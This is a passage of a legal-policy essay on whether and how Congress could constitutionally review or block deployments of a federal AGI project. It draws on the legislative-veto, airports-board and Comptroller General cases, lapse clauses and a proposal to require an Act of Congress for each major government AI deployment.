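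Stevens then set out a rule that has governed such schemes ever since. An agent of Congress could not use the board's power if it was executive, and if it was legislative, Congress had to exercise it through bicameralism and presentment. He saw no need to decide which it was, because the board was unconstitutional either way.

This dilemma defeats most arguments for a leaders' committee over AGI deployments, even if the leaders could only block certain steps and would not run the project. The airport board also had only a negative power and had never used it, having voted not to disapprove the master plan. People who lived under the flight paths could still sue. The Court compared the veto to the sword over Damocles and reasoned that the authority had surely drawn up its plan with the board in mind. The people running an AGI project would likewise choose which systems to build partly by guessing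 which ones the leaders would let them use.

Justice White dissented again, this time with Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Marshall. He argued that the board wasn't federal. Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority by their own laws, the authority had set up the board under its own bylaws, and no one had forced any of them to accept the lease. Congress often attaches conditions to what it gives the states. In 1987 the Court had let it withhold highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. White added that the framers had considered barring members of Congress from state office and decided against it. He also complained that the Court had never before struck down a body on these grounds when neither Congress nor the executive branch objected to it.

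Stevens replied that the highway case was about the balance between the federal government and the states, and a state can look after its own interests when it bargains. The separation of powers protects the public, which took no part in the negotiations. If the board were lawful, Congress could attach one like it to almost any federal grant. I think this last argument is the stronger one, even for someone who finds this board harmless.

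White's argument would be hard to apply to an AGI statute, since the project would be federal from the start. A drafter could try to use it by offering a state money for a data centre on condition that the state set up a review board of congressional leaders, but that would repeat the airport scheme.

White's dissent also contains an argument against a committee of congressional leaders. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding another federal office while they serve. If the airport board held federal executive power, White wrote, that ban would have settled the case without any theory about agents. The majority left the question open. A permanent seat with power over a federal project looks much like a federal office, so a statute that gave one to the Speaker would face this objection as well as the majority's. A proposal to have a committee of leaders approve the first use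 of nuclear weapons faces the same problems.

### Congress changes the board

Within six months of the ruling, Congress rewrote the law to keep the board and remove its most obvious faults.

| | The board of 1986 | The board of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sit on it | Members of Congress, nearly all from named committees | Frequent users of the airports with experience of aviation, registered to vote outside Maryland, Virginia and Washington |
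| Who chose them | The authority's directors, from the congressional leaders' lists | The same, but the directors could ask for more names |
| Who could remove them | In effect Congress, by changing committee seats | The directors, for cause |
| What it could do | Veto major decisions | Recommend changes, and send a decision to Congress if the directors refused them |

The D.C. Circuit struck down the new board too, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority*. Judge James Buckley (1994) noted that eight of the nine people appointed under the rules were members of Congress from the relevant committees, and the ninth was a former Secretary of Transportation. The board had thirty days or ten "legislative days", whichever was longer, to make a recommendation. Legislative days excluded weekends and congressional recesses, and Buckley could see no reason for that except the convenience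 of members of Congress. The directors could reject a list of candidates, but they lost the power to take major decisions if more than four seats stayed empty, so he had little doubt that Congress would win a standoff.

The harder question was whether the board had significant power without a veto. If the directors rejected a recommendation, their decision could not take effect for sixty legislative days, while Congress considered a joint resolution against it. In practice that meant three to six months, a long time to delay an airport's budget or a bond issue. If the board was satisfied, the decision could take effect at once. The board could also put items on the directors' agenda and speak at their meetings.

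The authority compared the board's power to delay decisions to an ordinary report-and-wait provision. Even its opponents conceded that Congress could lawfully have made every decision wait, which would have delayed more decisions than the unlawful arrangement. But Buckley distinguished a delay that applies automatically from one that somebody can choose to impose. The board could offer the directors quick approval in return for a change they did not want, or even a concession on an unrelated matter. The authority replied that Congress influences agencies all the time through means such as hearings and budgets. Buckley agreed, but he thought that such influence was persuasion, while the board's power over the directors was coercion.

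The power to choose which deployments to delay could give the leaders nearly as much leverage over an AGI project as a veto. If a rival country seemed close to deploying a similar system, the project's director might agree to almost any change the leaders asked for to avoid a three-month delay. A statute that let the leaders decide which deployments had to wait would therefore have the defect that made the second board unconstitutional, but a statute that made every major deployment wait sixty days would not.

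Both versions of the airport law provided that if a court stopped the board from doing its work, the authority would lose the power to make the decisions that the board reviewed. Buckley called this a "drop-dead" clause. An AGI statute could likewise provide that, if a court strikes down the approval condition, the project may begin no major deployment until Congress passes a new law. This would prevent the President from keeping the power without the check, but it could also make a lawsuit easier to bring. In the airports case, the neighbours had standing partly because a ruling against the veto would, under this clause, stop the master plan they disliked.

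### Choosing the members, or sending an observer

Congressional leaders also cannot appoint outsiders to the approval board. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), after Congress had reserved the power to appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The Court held that anyone with significant authority under federal law must be appointed in one of the ways listed in Article II, none of which allows appointment by congressional leaders. A board of technical experts with power over deployments, such as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would therefore be unconstitutional if the Speaker picked the experts. Congress can suggest names, because the airports opinion distinguished a list of recommendations, like the one for Comptroller General, from a list that the appointing body has to use.

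A nonvoting congressional observer among the officials who decide on deployments would also face a constitutional objection, even if the observer only heard the evidence and perhaps spoke. The Federal Election Commission once had two nonvoting members who were officers of Congress, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that their membership was unconstitutional. The commission had argued that the two officers only informed and advised. The court answered that advice implies influence, which must have been why Congress put them there, and that their "mere presence" on a body with executive powers was enough to violate the Constitution.

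This strict rule comes from an appeals court. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but then dismissed it. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless thought the ruling was correct, and described any law that puts members or agents of Congress on a board outside the legislative branch as "immediately suspect". The Office would probably give the same advice about a congressional observer on an AGI deployment board.

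The rule can look artificial, since the same court accepted that Congress may influence agencies through hearings, funding and direct communication. A committee chairman can telephone the project's director and urge delay, but can't have a seat in the room where the officials make the decision. The distinction makes some sense, because a person with a permanent seat can shape the options before anyone outside knows what they are. However, people worried about a secretive project would want an observer there for the same reason.

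### The dispute over the Library of Congress

A current lawsuit concerns the opposite problem, whether the President can take control of an office that Congress regards as its own. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The administration dismissed the Register, Shira Perlmutter, two days after Hayden.

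Perlmutter argues that only a lawful Librarian can dismiss her and that Blanche isn't one, because the law on filling vacancies covers executive agencies and the Library isn't an executive agency. The administration answers that the Library counts as an executive agency under that law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*. It also argues that the President may in any case dismiss anyone who uses executive power on the President's behalf.

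In September 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let Perlmutter return to work while the case continued. The majority thought her removal "likely unlawful" and found that she "does not exercise substantial executive power" (IPWatchdog, *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump*, 2025). Judge Justin Walker dissented. In his view, issuing registrations and making rules are executive work, and courts have found that the Librarian does such work too (The Washington Times, 2025).

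On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused for now to let the administration remove Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, but said that its order was "not a ruling on the merits", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). A day earlier, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court had let Presidents dismiss members of agency boards despite laws that protect them. Constitutional Accountability Center's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* describes a September brief in which two members of Congress told the D.C. Circuit that the Register is a legislative officer. By early October the administration was asking that court to let the removal go ahead, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

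Even a complete victory for Perlmutter would not help Congress place the approval power in an office like hers. Her case is stronger the less executive power she has, and the power to block AGI deployments would be a major executive power. If Congress gave that power to a similar officer, a court could follow *Bowsher* and take it away, or it could treat the officer as part of the executive branch and let the President dismiss anyone in the post who refused approval.

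The Office of Legal Counsel took something like the second approach in 1996. It defended the Librarian's power to review certain copyright decisions, arguing that the President could probably remove the Librarian at will. It tolerated other legislative agencies largely because they were old and Presidents had long accepted them, but called it "highly doubtful" that Congress could create new ones with power over executive officials.

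### Inspecting, advising and delaying

Members and officers of Congress may still gather information, although the courts have denied them the power to decide. Committees can hold hearings and demand records, and the Comptroller General can audit the AGI project and publish its safety test results as far as secrecy allows. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that such oversight is generally lawful, although the President may sometimes withhold information by claiming executive privilege.

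Reporting duties are generally lawful, but a statute could be challenged if it made the project's director send test results to Congress and the President at the same time, so that no one in the White House could edit them first. In a 1996 memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel objected to simultaneous reports, particularly on defence and foreign affairs, because they weaken the President's control over what the executive branch tells Congress. It conceded that courts might uphold them for an agency with limited domestic duties, so the requirement would have a better chance of surviving if the AGI project did medical research than if the Pentagon ran it. When the office published the memorandum in 2002, it warned that parts of it might no longer reflect its advice.

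Nothing in *Bowsher* prevents the Comptroller General from also giving advice, as long as the project remains free to ignore it. A public finding that a system had failed its tests would not bind the President, but it could embarrass the project and help its opponents in Congress win votes for a law.

The line is hardest to draw for the power to delay. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a company that loses a government contract can protest to the Comptroller General. When *Hechinger* was decided, a protest automatically held up the contract for up to ninety working days while the Comptroller General investigated. The Comptroller General could end the delay early by dismissing a frivolous protest, and could recommend a remedy if the agency had broken the law. The agency did not have to follow the recommendation, but the Comptroller General would report its refusal to Congress.

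Two federal appeals courts upheld this system, the Third Circuit in *Ameron* (1986) and the Ninth Circuit in *Lear Siegler* (1988). The Third Circuit acknowledged that officials might sometimes change their decisions to avoid a dispute with the Comptroller General, but thought the disruption was small. The Ninth Circuit said that the delay forced "nothing more than a dialogue". Buckley later explained why these rulings did not justify upholding the airport board. A losing bidder had to start the Comptroller General's process, whereas the board could act on its own. More importantly, an agency that urgently needed the contract could override the delay with a written finding, but the airport's directors had no similar way to override the board.

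An AGI statute could follow the contracting law fairly closely. For example, a safety researcher on the project could file a complaint that a planned deployment had skipped a required test. The complaint would pause the deployment for thirty days while the Comptroller General checked the records and made a recommendation. The head of the department could end the pause by stating in writing why the country couldn't wait and sending a copy to the congressional leaders.

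This power would be easier to defend in court than any other that let the Comptroller General delay a deployment, but a court could still strike it down. The contract cases involved purchasing, and a court might be less willing to accept a delay to a military system. The Ninth Circuit also stressed that the Comptroller General could not consider whether a purchase was wise. The statute would have to limit the review in the same way, to whether the project had done the tests and not whether it should deploy the system. Under the override, a President determined to deploy could still do so if the department head signed the finding.

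## The view that the legislative veto should be lawful

Under the contracting model, a department head who wants to deploy can end the delay with a signature, but a legislative veto would let Congress stop the deployment. The Supreme Court forbade such vetoes in 1983, though some judges and scholars have never accepted the ruling. Justice White made the fullest case against it in his dissent, and a dispute over tariffs revived his argument in 2026.

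### Justice White's bargain

Dissenting in *Chadha*, Justice White argued that the Supreme Court had left Congress with two bad options. It could try to write laws detailed enough to cover every situation an agency might meet, which he thought hopeless, or it could hand over the power and lose control of how the executive branch used it. The veto had let Congress avoid this choice by granting a broad power on condition that it could object to particular uses. Presidents accepted the condition because they wanted the power.

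Some people welcomed the loss of the veto for this reason. A memorandum from the Reagan White House, now in the Reagan Library, argued that Congress would delegate more carefully once it had no "second bite" at agency decisions. That is plausible for a law on gas prices, where Congress knows roughly what it is regulating, but less so for an AGI project. The members who voted to create one would not know what its systems could do or what anyone would want to use them for. They could ban a few uses, but could not sensibly judge most deployments until the systems existed.

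White's history of the bargain is mostly right. President Hoover asked for power to reorganise the government in 1929 and himself suggested that Congress review the results. Congress agreed in 1932, and over the next fifty years it blocked 23 of the 115 reorganisation plans Presidents sent it. It also attached vetoes to more than thirty wartime grants of power, and later to laws on the space programme and nuclear agreements, which are perhaps the most similar to an AGI project. But the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) records that Hoover questioned whether the veto was constitutional within a year. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act, which let him arm America's allies, while privately believing that its veto was unconstitutional. A President could likewise sign an AGI statute despite doubts about its veto and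 act on those doubts later.

White agreed that a bill needs both chambers and the President, but he denied that blocking an executive decision is like passing a bill. A chamber that uses a veto can only reject what an official has proposed, much as a President who vetoes a bill does not make law. White also pointed out that agencies issue rules that have the force of law, though neither chamber has voted on them. If Congress can delegate that power, he saw no reason why it could not keep a check on it. The Court had let Congress make some farm regulations depend on a vote of the affected farmers. So, he observed, the majority's reading of Article I would apparently let Congress give private citizens a veto over deportation decisions but not keep one for itself.

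In *Chevron and Chadha*, Postell (2026) argues that if the work of agencies is not legislative, then a vote to stop it need not be legislative either. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounts the opposing argument of Rex Lee, the Solicitor General in 1983, in *Checks and Balances (with Curt Bradley)*, an episode of the podcast Dissenting Opinions. Lee told the justices that if a veto is legislation, it needs both chambers and the President, and if it is anything else, Congress has no power to do it. White's dissent answers the first point much better than the second, which became the basis for the ruling against the Comptroller General three years later.

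White's most careful argument was about the status quo, which was that the law made Chadha deportable. As White read the law, the Attorney General's decision only postponed the deportation, and Chadha could stay for good only if neither chamber objected. Chadha's legal position would therefore change only if the executive branch, the House and the Senate all accepted it, just as with a private bill to let him stay.

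White's reasoning would uphold some versions of the example statute but not others, while the majority's rule treats them all alike. Suppose the statute bans major deployments but lifts the ban when the project proposes one and neither chamber objects within sixty days. Each deployment then has the consent of the executive branch and, at least tacitly, of both chambers. Requiring both chambers to approve by concurrent resolution would fit White's reasoning even better, because their consent would be explicit. But if the House alone could give permission, the project could deploy without the Senate's consent, so White's argument would not save the statute.

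White also thought that a veto either chamber could use alone was easier to justify constitutionally than one that required both. If both chambers must object to block a deployment, it can go ahead even if one has voted against it, and so without the agreement of both chambers that a law would have needed.

White's argument is weakest where it treats a chamber's silence as approval. House leaders who wanted to avoid a hard vote could let the sixty days run out, and it is a stretch to call that the House's approval. The court of appeals had made the same objection in Chadha's case. A drafter who found White persuasive would do better to require both chambers to vote.

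### The tariff case and the recovery problem

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law did not authorise tariffs.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed and warned that a power, once granted, might be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Congress can grant a power by simple majority, and the President will gladly sign the bill. If Congress later wants the power back, the President can veto that bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. This is the recovery problem, which Gorsuch called the "retrieval problem". Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, found the argument compelling.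 Vikram Amar had made much the same point in 1996, when the President was a Democrat.

Gorsuch's remedy was for judges to refuse to read an unclear law as a grant of enormous power, not to bring back the veto. This remedy would do little to restrain an AGI project, since a Congress that created one would presumably explicitly authorize the project to deploy its systems.

Others concluded that the veto should return. The emergency powers that the President had used for the tariffs originally came with one, because Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Jonathan Zasloff, the law professor who called for the veto's return in Legal Planet, adds that the old rules guaranteed a prompt vote in each chamber, which senators could not block by filibuster. He thinks that if members could act, they would be under pressure to do so. Today the Speaker can say that a vote to repeal the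 tariffs is pointless because the President would veto the repeal. Zasloff also expects that Congress would grant useful powers more readily if it could easily stop their misuse. But he concedes that the veto would not by itself restore the balance between Congress and the President, given how rarely the present Congress has resisted him.

The political scientist Glassman argues in *SCOTUS, tariffs, IEEPA, and the legislative veto* that Congress never enacted the emergency law in the form that Presidents now use. Majorities in both chambers had voted against the tariffs, so the original veto would almost certainly have ended them. Glassman blames the Court for removing the veto and leaving the power in place. That is a little unfair, because the justices never ruled on the emergency law. Congress itself rewrote it in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Glassman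 does also criticise how Congress repaired its laws after 1983.

Glassman would revive the legislative veto only for votes by both chambers against a particular use of a power that belongs wholly to Congress, and he calls even that a close constitutional question. White, by contrast, would have started with the veto of a single chamber. The Constitution gives power over tariffs to Congress alone, but a President who wanted to put an AGI system in charge of air defences would claim some of the authority to do so as commander in chief. Glassman's veto would therefore apply more easily to a system that processed tax returns than to one that chose military targets.

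The *Texas Law Review* published a study of the recovery problem written before the ruling, Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*. It takes no position on reviving the veto, but it does sort powers by how hard they are to recover. The hardest are those that Congress gives to the President or to officials whom the President can dismiss at will, because the person who benefits from the power can also veto its return. *Delegation Running Ratchet* lists four features that make recovery easier:

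- officials whom the President can dismiss only for cause
- a legislative veto
- a time limit
- control over money

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 and most for-cause removal protection in June 2026. A drafter who wants to ease the recovery problem for an AGI project must now rely mainly on time limits and funding.

### Why Congress might find an AGI project hard to rein in

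Tariffs are easier to reverse than the deployment of an AGI system, because the government can stop collecting them and refund what it took. If the project put a system in charge of defending military networks, the armed forces might reorganise around it and lose the staff who used to do the work. By the time a majority in Congress regretted the deployment, switching the system off might be dangerous. A legislative veto would let a simple majority act before the deployment, when stopping it would do the least harm.

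The President would also have more reason to keep the power as the systems improved. A President might trade control of a mediocre system for something else, but it's harder to imagine one giving up control of the most capable system in the world, particularly if other countries were close behind.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, replied to Gorsuch that Congress can use its control over spending, new legislation and appointments to make the President accept limits. Because both chambers must pass any appropriation, either one can insist on conditions by itself. Kavanaugh wrote that "Congress holds the cards" and cited earlier laws that had narrowed Presidents' powers. Lawfare agreed with him and cited the limits that Congress had put on transferring prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay. Gorsuch did not deny that Congress has these tools, but he thought that using them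 to recover power was possible rather than easy.

Kavanaugh's answer would work well for an AGI project that had to ask Congress for money every year. Building data centres and training new systems is expensive, so the project's director would have to listen to the appropriations committees. But the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI wanted Congress to grant multiyear authority, which would weaken the committees' influence. Congress also can't stop the project from using its last system by refusing to fund the next one, and a narrow use of a finished system may cost little. *Delegation Running Ratchet* also notes that control over money fails when a power raises money, as the power to impose tariffs does. A project that sold its systems' services and kept the proceeds could continue without an appropriation. Congress should at least make it pay its earnings into the Treasury.

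Eichensehr (2021) offers Congress a partial substitute for the legislative veto. If both chambers pass a measure opposing a presidential action and the President vetoes it, Eichensehr argues that courts should count that opposition against the President and read the President's claimed authority narrowly. Suppose the AGI statute let the project deploy systems "for national security" and the President used that phrase to justify monitoring domestic protests. A vetoed joint resolution could then help a plaintiff persuade a court that the phrase did not authorize the monitoring. It would not help if the statute clearly allowed the deployment or if nobody had standing to sue.

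### Doubts about the veto, and the Court's answer

Bradley doubts that the legislative veto was as valuable as its admirers think. In *Reassessing the Legislative Veto*, Bradley (2021) disputes the common claim that the loss of the veto is a chief reason why Presidents escape control, particularly in foreign affairs. On the podcast, Bradley drew on studies from before 1983 which found that vetoes mainly gave interest groups another place to lobby. A group had to win over fewer members than it would need to pass a law. A chamber voting on a veto also doesn't have to follow the kind of court-enforceable procedures that bind an agency. Joe Biden, then a senator, wrote after the ruling that it was probably good for Congress because it would relieve members of some lobbying, although he thought war powers and foreign affairs might still need extra checks.

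The lobbying over an AGI deployment could be fierce. The company that built the system would want Congress to allow the deployment, and its rivals might want it blocked. But Congress would vote on perhaps a few deployments a year, each important enough for journalists and voters to follow. That would make quiet deals harder than they were over trade rules or individual deportations, unless the debate and the evidence were classified.

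Congress might also fail to use a veto if it had one. A campaigner for reform of emergency powers, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, once believed that the 1983 ruling had ruined the emergency laws. After five years of work on the subject, the campaigner concluded that Congress had not used the veto effectively before the Court took it away. This is a fair criticism of Congress but a weaker argument against the veto, since a President may drop a plan because Congress could object, and the record of votes would not show that.

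The veto could return only if the Supreme Court reversed itself, and its most recent statement on the subject was discouraging. White had thought it incomprehensible that Congress would put a plainly unconstitutional device into nearly 200 laws over fifty years. Defenders of independent agencies made a similar appeal to long practice in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts rejected what he called a "practice-makes-perfect theory of congressional power" and gave *Chadha* as his example.

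Gorsuch joined that opinion in full. In a separate concurrence he worried that Presidents would now control vast powers that Congress had meant for independent agencies, and he asked how Congress would respond, "if realistically it can". So at least one justice sees the recovery problem, though he has shown no sign of wanting to solve it with a legislative veto.

### What survives when the veto falls

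If Congress put a veto into the AGI statute anyway, a court that reached the question would almost certainly strike down the veto. The court would then decide whether the rest of the statute stands by asking whether it could work without the veto and whether Congress would have passed it without one.

Congress's lawyers argued in Chadha's case that if the Court struck down the veto, it should also strike down the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. A 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, written from their side and now on the Cato Institute's website, calls this a major consideration in the case. Justice Rehnquist agreed with the lawyers in a dissent that White joined, and the law's history supported their argument. In 1947 the Justice Department asked for final authority to cancel deportations, but Congress refused and tightened its own control. However, the immigration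 law contained a standard clause that kept the rest of the law in force if any part was struck down. The majority relied on that clause, so the Attorney General kept the power to suspend deportations without the veto as a check.

The Court went further in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). The law that deregulated the airlines required them to give hiring preference to workers who had lost their jobs as a result, and it let either chamber veto the Labor Secretary's regulations on the subject. The airlines hoped the hiring duty would be struck down along with the veto. The Court unanimously removed the veto and kept the duty, although the law had no severability clause. It said that the lack of such a clause does not suggest that Congress wanted the provisions to be struck down together.

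That also weakens an argument Above the Law makes about emergency powers. It contrasts the immigration law with the National Emergencies Act, which has no severability clause. The missing clause helps a challenger, but since *Alaska Airlines* it is not decisive. Lower courts have generally cut out the veto and kept the rest of the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the Supreme Court has never said they always must.

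The Court did accept in the airline case that some powers might be so broad or controversial that Congress would not have granted them without a strong check. Two months earlier, in *City of New Haven v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit had struck down a power along with its veto for a similar reason. The power came from a 1974 law that let Presidents put off spending money that Congress had appropriated, unless either chamber objected. Congress had passed the law to stop Presidents from withholding money, and the court could not believe that Congress would have let them do so without a veto. Lawyers for Congress could make much the same argument about a veto over AGI deployments, especially if the committee reports and floor debates showed that members had voted for the project only because of the veto.

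It would be unwise to rely on this. The Court still presumes that it should save as much of a law as it can. When *Slaughter* removed the job protection of federal trade commissioners, a footnote defended cutting out the invalid limit and leaving the agency's powers in place. Notice & Comment's *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* argues that this approach may look sensible in each case but steadily expands presidential power. Courts ask whether Congress would have preferred the law without the check or no law at all. Often Congress would most likely have passed a different law with a different check, but a court cannot write one. The President is left with power free of the original check and can veto any bill to take it back.

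The choice would be harder if the example statute said that the project may not begin a major deployment until both chambers approve by concurrent resolution. A court that struck out only the words about approval would leave a permanent ban. If it struck out the whole sentence, the project could deploy without Congress's approval. The D.C. Circuit took the second course in the case on the HUD reorganisation, removing the ban together with the committees' power to lift it. Drafters who would rather keep the ban should say so in the statute.

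### A clause that makes the power lapse

Congress could settle the matter in advance with a lapse clause:

> If a court holds in a final judgment that Congress may not block a major deployment by concurrent resolution, the project loses its authority to begin major deployments until Congress renews that authority by law.

The clause would not make the veto lawful. But the clause itself would not share the veto's defect, because both chambers would have passed it and the President would have signed it as part of the statute.

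Congress's lawyers asked for this result in 1983 but had no clause to support them. Three years later Congress put one in the airports law, the "drop-dead" clause that Judge Buckley described. The Supreme Court struck down the board without questioning the clause, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

Courts usually respect what a statute says about severability. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Kavanaugh's plurality opinion for three justices said that courts should follow a severability clause, whether it tells them to keep the rest of the law or to strike it down, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. But judges may resist a clause that looks like a threat. In 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ignored a clause that would have struck down an entire law raising the pay of legislators and judges if any part of it fell, because the court thought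 the clause was meant to put pressure on the judges who would hear the case. An AGI lapse clause has a better justification, because it preserves the terms on which Congress agreed to the project. Congress should record that reason in the statute. If the project were part of a larger defence bill with a standard severability clause, the statute should also say which clause prevails.

A lapse clause would change what a President could gain by resisting the veto:

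| What happens after Congress objects to a deployment | Without a lapse clause | With a lapse clause |
|---|---|---|
| The project obeys | It loses one deployment | It loses one deployment and can propose others |
| The project goes ahead and nobody can sue | The deployment stands | The deployment stands, because no court has ruled |
| The project goes ahead and someone sues successfully over the veto | The veto falls and the project can deploy freely | The veto falls and the project can begin no more deployments |

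Without the clause, a President who dislikes the veto should welcome a lawsuit. In Chadha's case, the executive branch agreed with the man it was trying to deport that the veto was unconstitutional, and it ended up with more power than Congress had given it. With the clause, a ruling against the veto would end all future deployments, so the Justice Department would have reason to defend the veto in court or to argue that the plaintiff had no standing. If the project could expect approval for most of its deployments, obeying an occasional objection would be better than risking them all.

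The scheme is weakest in the case shown in the table's second row. If nobody could sue, the President could ignore Congress without triggering the clause. If the drafters instead made the authority lapse whenever the project defied an objection, a vote that never went to the President would again have legal force, and a court would treat it as another legislative veto. It would be safer to keep the clause and also make the authority expire every two years. Glassman recommends such time limits for powers that used to carry a veto.

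The clause would also give opponents a way to obstruct the project, as the airports clause did for people who lived near National Airport. Someone harmed by an AGI deployment, such as a contractor whose work the system had taken over, might challenge the veto in court to trigger the clause. A win would halt new deployments even if Congress had never objected to one. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build might welcome that, but members of Congress who supported the project might refuse to vote for the clause, and a President might refuse to sign it.

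Once the authority had lapsed, the recovery problem would work in Congress's favour. The President would need a new law to resume deployments, and either chamber could refuse to pass it or demand a different check in return. But the clause quoted above only stops new deployments, so systems already in use would keep running. If Congress wanted those switched off too, it would have to allow time for people to take over their work, because a judge might hesitate to strike down the veto if the ruling would shut off a system guarding military networks overnight.

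## The view that each major deployment should need its own Act of Congress

Under a lapse clause, the AGI project would need a new law only if a court struck down the veto. Cullen O'Keefe would require new laws from the start. In his plan, a statute forbids the riskiest official uses of AI, and the President must get Congress to pass another statute for each exception. Congress would act only by making laws, so the plan avoids the defect that made the legislative veto unconstitutional. Most of its difficulties are practical, because Congress struggles to pass a budget on time and would also have to evaluate complicated AI systems.

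### From a general ban to a single exception

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) is about the whole executive branch rather than an AGI project. O'Keefe wrote it while Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was challenging in court the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The case had started an argument about which uses of AI the law should forbid. O'Keefe thought Congress should settle many of those questions but could not foresee them all, so he wanted it to review individual systems as well.

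Congress would first list the government functions that need protection. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. The law would then ban AI in those functions unless another statute allowed it. He compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular armed forces from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it. Many agencies do no work of this kind and could keep using AI as before.

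The ban would have two exceptions from the start. Agencies could use narrow AI systems, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. They could also develop and test systems meant for protected functions, since otherwise they would have nothing concrete to show Congress. He would give them a generous budget for prototypes, partly to attract companies that might otherwise not want to build something Congress could reject.

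While an agency worked on a prototype, it would brief the relevant committees and ask them which tests to run. The President would then send Congress a request that describes the models and their safeguards, reports the test results, and specifies who may operate the system, for what purposes, and how the agency may change it later. Congress could bargain over any of these terms, add an expiry date, demand regular reports, or provide that the approval ends if the agency breaks a condition. It would then vote on an ordinary bill. If the bill became law, it would permit that one deployment and leave the ban in force for everything else.

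Officials who wilfully deployed a system without approval, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe models this on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated.

If the statute let a committee end an approval by declaring that the agency had broken its terms, the committee could stop a deployment by itself, and the courts would treat that as a legislative veto. A safer statute would let a judge decide whether the agency had broken the terms, or would make the approval depend on a plain fact, such as whether the agency had filed its quarterly report.

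### Why Congress should look at individual systems

O'Keefe worries most that AI could remove a check on the President that the Constitution hardly mentions. A President needs soldiers, investigators and prosecutors to carry out orders, and they don't all want what the President wants. They have their own duty to obey the law, and they can go to prison for breaking it. The government could build an AI system that has no conscience or career and obeys every order. One such system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so it could do more harm than one bad official.

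His example is a system that combines data the government already holds or can buy, including intelligence reports, camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whom to recommend for prosecution. Such a system would probably find thousands of real offences. But a government could also use it to investigate political opponents and not allies, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out unfairly.

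O'Keefe compares his plan to Senate confirmation. The Senate examines the people at the top of each department because it doesn't have time to examine everyone. He argues that if a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

The comparison also supports O'Keefe's case for reviewing systems one at a time. He has argued elsewhere that government AI should follow the law, but the law has gaps, and a clever system could find them. AI companies deal with this partly by giving their models a general character as well as fixed rules. Congress could hardly define good character in a statute, but it can judge the character of a particular candidate, as the Senate tries to do at every confirmation hearing.

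This is a persuasive reason for the plan, but it would not work as a legal foundation, because the Senate's power over appointments is one of the few cases in which the Constitution lets a single chamber act alone, and Congress can't extend it to software. O'Keefe doesn't try to extend it, and his requirement is harder to meet than confirmation, because a nominee for an executive post needs only a majority of the Senate, while a system would also need the approval of the House.

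O'Keefe's plan also doesn't quite fit an AGI project. The functions he lists are mostly domestic, so the list would not cover a system that chose targets abroad. The exception for development is a bigger problem, because a project could let its newest system run the research on a successor, call this development, and never ask Congress. An AGI statute based on the plan would have to count that use of the system as a major deployment and limit the exception to tests in which people still direct the research.

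### Why one chamber may refuse by doing nothing

Either chamber could stop a deployment under this plan by voting against the approval bill or never taking it up. This power closely resembles the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha*, but the Court asked whether a chamber's action changed anyone's legal position. Refusing to pass an approval bill doesn't, because an existing law, passed by both chambers and presented to the President, already bars the project from deploying the system.

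Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress's approval of a deployment has legal effect only after both chambers have passed the bill and sent it to the President, and a refusal has no legal effect. A law that forbade deployments until the House agreed would be different, because it would let one chamber lift a ban that it could not have imposed alone. Chief Justice Burger wrote in the Comptroller General's case that after Congress passes a law, it can control how officials carry it out only indirectly, by passing another law. Congress would be doing that when it passed an approval statute.

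### The REINS Act and the disguised veto

Republicans in Congress have been trying since 2009 to apply a similar requirement to regulation. The Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act, or REINS Act, covers major rules, which are mainly those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. No major rule could take effect permanently until Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would have about 70 working days to do so, under special procedures that limit debate and prevent a filibuster. In an emergency, the President could put a rule into force for up to 90 days without approval. The House passed versions of the bill in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them. Supporters introduced it again in 2025.

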